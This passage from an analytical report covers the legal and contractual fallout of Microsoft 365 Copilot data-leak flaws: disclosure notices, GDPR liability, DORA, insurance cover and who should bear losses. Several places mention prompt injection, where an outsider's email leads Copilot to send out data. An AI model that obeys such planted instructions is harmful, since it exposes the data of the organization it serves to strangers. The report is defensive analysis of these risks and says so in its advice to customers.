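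The notice on SearchLeak is typical. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes the flaw in one sentence, rates it critical, marks it as not exploited and tells users that there is nothing for them to do. It gives no date when the flaw first existed and doesn't identify the customers it exposed. A notice from Microsoft on another Copilot flaw uses the same wording. (The Next Web found that the US National Vulnerability Database gives SearchLeak the same severity score as Microsoft, 6.5, and not 7.5 as other reports stated.)

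"No action" is accurate in that customers don't have to install anything, but a law firm can't learn from it whether someone took a client's file in March. "Not exploited" is more reassuring, but Microsoft doesn't explain in the notice how it checked. It may have searched its logs for matching requests and found none, or it may just have received no reports. A log search would justify much more confidence than a lack of reports, particularly for attacks in which the data left from Microsoft's own servers.

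After such a notice, a customer can search its own audit log, as far back as it goes, and send Microsoft some specific questions:

- When could an attacker first have used the flaw?
- Did Microsoft search its server logs for signs of the attack, and how far back do those logs go?
- Did any suspicious request involve our tenant?
- If Microsoft couldn't search part of the period, which part?

The customer has limited grounds to insist on answers. In the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum, the contract that governs how it handles customers' data, Microsoft (2025) promises detailed information about a "Security Incident", defined as a breach that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data, or to unauthorized access. A flaw that nobody is known to have used doesn't qualify. Customers can also request an audit if Microsoft's standard reports don't meet their legal requirements.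 Because the customer pays for the audit, including Microsoft's time, a firm with 20 lawyers almost certainly wouldn't request one, though a bank might.

Customers learn least about a flaw while it is still unpatched. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft has good reason to withhold details during such a period, because they would help attackers, but it could still warn customers without them. For example, it could recommend that executives' copilots ignore outside email for the next month. Attackers would learn little from this, since email injection is already public knowledge. The drawback is that warnings would be frequent, and administrators might learn to ignore them.

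### Duties under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the addendum, the customer is normally the controller and Microsoft the processor. The GDPR requires both to provide security appropriate to the risk.

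The controller usually faces the regulator first, as the University of Agder did over its open Teams folders. A controller must also assess the effects of a new use of personal data in advance if it is likely to create a high risk for people. The British data protection regulator did this for its own use of Copilot, and its draft assessment runs to 169 pages (ICO, 2024).

Under the addendum, the customer is solely responsible for deciding whether the product's security meets its needs, and agrees that Microsoft's measures are appropriate to the risk. These clauses could matter in a dispute between the two companies, but a regulator can reach its own view.

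Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a clinic's Microsoft copilot leaks the records of 200 patients and a court awards each of them €1,000. The patients could collect the whole €200,000 from the clinic, which could then seek Microsoft's share from Microsoft. The contract between the two companies can't reduce the patients' claims, but Microsoft could argue that the contract's liability cap limits what it owes the clinic.

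A processor is liable only if it broke the duties that the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The addendum treats the contract, the product documentation and the customer's settings as the customer's complete instructions to Microsoft. A prompt injected through a stranger's email is none of these, so a customer could argue that Copilot acted outside its instructions when it followed the prompt. The argument is stronger for the CW1226324 fault, in which Copilot failed to apply a customer's setting. Microsoft could reply that it ran the service as documented, with reasonable security, and that a criminal defeated that security. No court appears to have decided the point.

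The deadlines for reporting a breach also depend on when each side learns of it. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a personal data breach. The controller then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

Microsoft commits to notifying affected customers within 72 hours of officially declaring an incident. If Microsoft and the customer each took their full 72 hours, the regulator would learn of the incident six days after the declaration. The investigation before the declaration could add much more time. Microsoft also states in the addendum that notifying a customer is not an admission of fault.

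News of a repaired flaw normally doesn't start either reporting period, because a flaw alone isn't a breach. A customer that reads about ReLeak and finds nothing unusual in its logs probably has nothing to report, though it should keep a record of what it checked. If the logs do show signs of a leak, it should assume a reporting period may have started.

### Banks and insurance

Financial firms have less freedom to accept a vendor's standard terms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it relies on an outside technology supplier. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights of access and audit. This requirement might cover a copilot that helps decide insurance claims, but may not cover one that drafts meeting notes.

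The law also gives supervisors some power that individual customers lack. In November 2025, European supervisors put Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services on a list of critical suppliers that they oversee directly. A supervisor is much better placed than a small bank to ask Microsoft what its logs show about a flaw it has fixed.

Insurance can cover part of what the vendor's cap leaves out, but some policies don't clearly cover prompt injection. A cyber policy may pay for "unauthorized access" to the customer's systems, but in EchoLeak Copilot used the employee's own authorized access, so an insurer could dispute such a claim. The customer should ask for written confirmation that the policy covers data sent out by an AI assistant following an outsider's instructions.

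Some insurers are also limiting their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The clauses apply to general liability policies rather than cyber policies, but a company may have been counting on both for cover.

A customer can lose its cyber insurance if it misdescribes its security controls to the insurer. In 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the policyholder, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two companies then agreed to void the policy. A company should therefore test that its executives' copilots ignore external email before telling its insurer that they do.

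### Protection that is off by default or costs extra

Customers have to turn on several of the most useful protections themselves, including the external-email rule and the blocks on overshared sites. Windows Central blamed EchoLeak on Copilot's default configuration in a headline, and Aim's researchers also put part of the blame there.

The best defence of these defaults is that no single setting suits everyone, and only the customer knows which of its employees handle merger papers. If Microsoft blocked external email for all customers, administrators might respond to complaints from sales teams by turning the rule off for everyone, without considering who needs it.

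Defaults matter most to organizations without anyone to study the settings. A small charity that buys five licences keeps the permissive default because nobody there knows there is another option. Microsoft could ask the administrator during setup whether Copilot should read strangers' email, and explain the consequences of each option on the same screen, so that the customer chooses deliberately.

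Charging for protection is harder to justify in some cases than others. A company that already pays for Copilot should get Restricted Content Discovery at no extra cost, but automatic labelling has long required Microsoft's E5 enterprise plan or an equivalent add-on. A company on the cheaper E3 plan can buy Copilot but must label most of its old files some other way.

The gap is wider for agents. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a product for managing and monitoring AI agents, for $15 per user per month. According to SAMexpert, to buy it a customer must already have E5, Business Premium or a particular security bundle, and E3 doesn't qualify. The alternative is E7, a plan launched in May 2026 that combines these products for $99 per user per month. For 1,000 employees, Agent 365 alone would cost $180,000 a year and E7 about $1.2 million. An organization that uses only Copilot's chat has less reason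 to pay for either.

It seems fair for Microsoft to charge for tools that sort out a customer's files, since the customer created the disorder and the tools have other uses. It is less fair to charge for a control that mainly compensates for a weakness in Copilot. By that standard, every Copilot licence should include the external-email rule, and customers should ask before the rule leaves preview whether it will be included.

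### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the vendor pay is that it can prevent the loss most cheaply. Only Microsoft could have stopped Teams from forwarding requests or Microsoft's servers from following links in new files. Suppose a repair would cost Microsoft £5 million, while workarounds would cost 10,000 customers £5,000 each. The customers would spend £50 million in total for weaker protection. If Microsoft owes each victim no more than a year's fees, it also has less financial reason to find such flaws before outsiders do, although it would still want to avoid bad publicity.

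The main argument for leaving losses with customers is that their own choices affect how much they could lose. A receptionist's licence costs the same as a general counsel's, so Microsoft can't tell from the fee that a leak from one would cost a thousand times as much as a leak from the other. If Microsoft had to pay for every loss in full, it would have to refuse customers such as law firms or raise prices for everyone, which would make careful organizations subsidize those that never corrected their permissions. One flaw also exposes all customers at once. If an attacker stole £500,000 worth of data from each of 10,000 customers, Microsoft would owe £5 billion.

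Both arguments are sound, but for different losses. Customers should bear the cost of leaks from payroll files they left open to the whole company, while Microsoft should bear more of the cost when data escapes through a sandbox it had documented as sealed. The current liability cap treats both cases the same because it is based on fees rather than on whose mistake caused the leak.

The SAFE AI Act, an American discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a law firm's copilot leaked a client's contract, the client would probably count as a third party, but the firm might not. Microsoft's Copilot runs on models that other companies trained, so a court would also have to decide whether the developer was Microsoft, its supplier or both.

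Until the law changes, a large customer can ask the vendor to accept a higher cap on its liability for leaks caused by flaws in its service, and to promise to search its logs after each leak. But even if Microsoft agreed to pay the manufacturer five times its annual fees, the manufacturer would get only £112,500 towards a £5 million loss. Unless it has insurance for the remaining £4.9 million, roughly, or could survive losing that much, it is safer to keep the lawyers' files out of Copilot.
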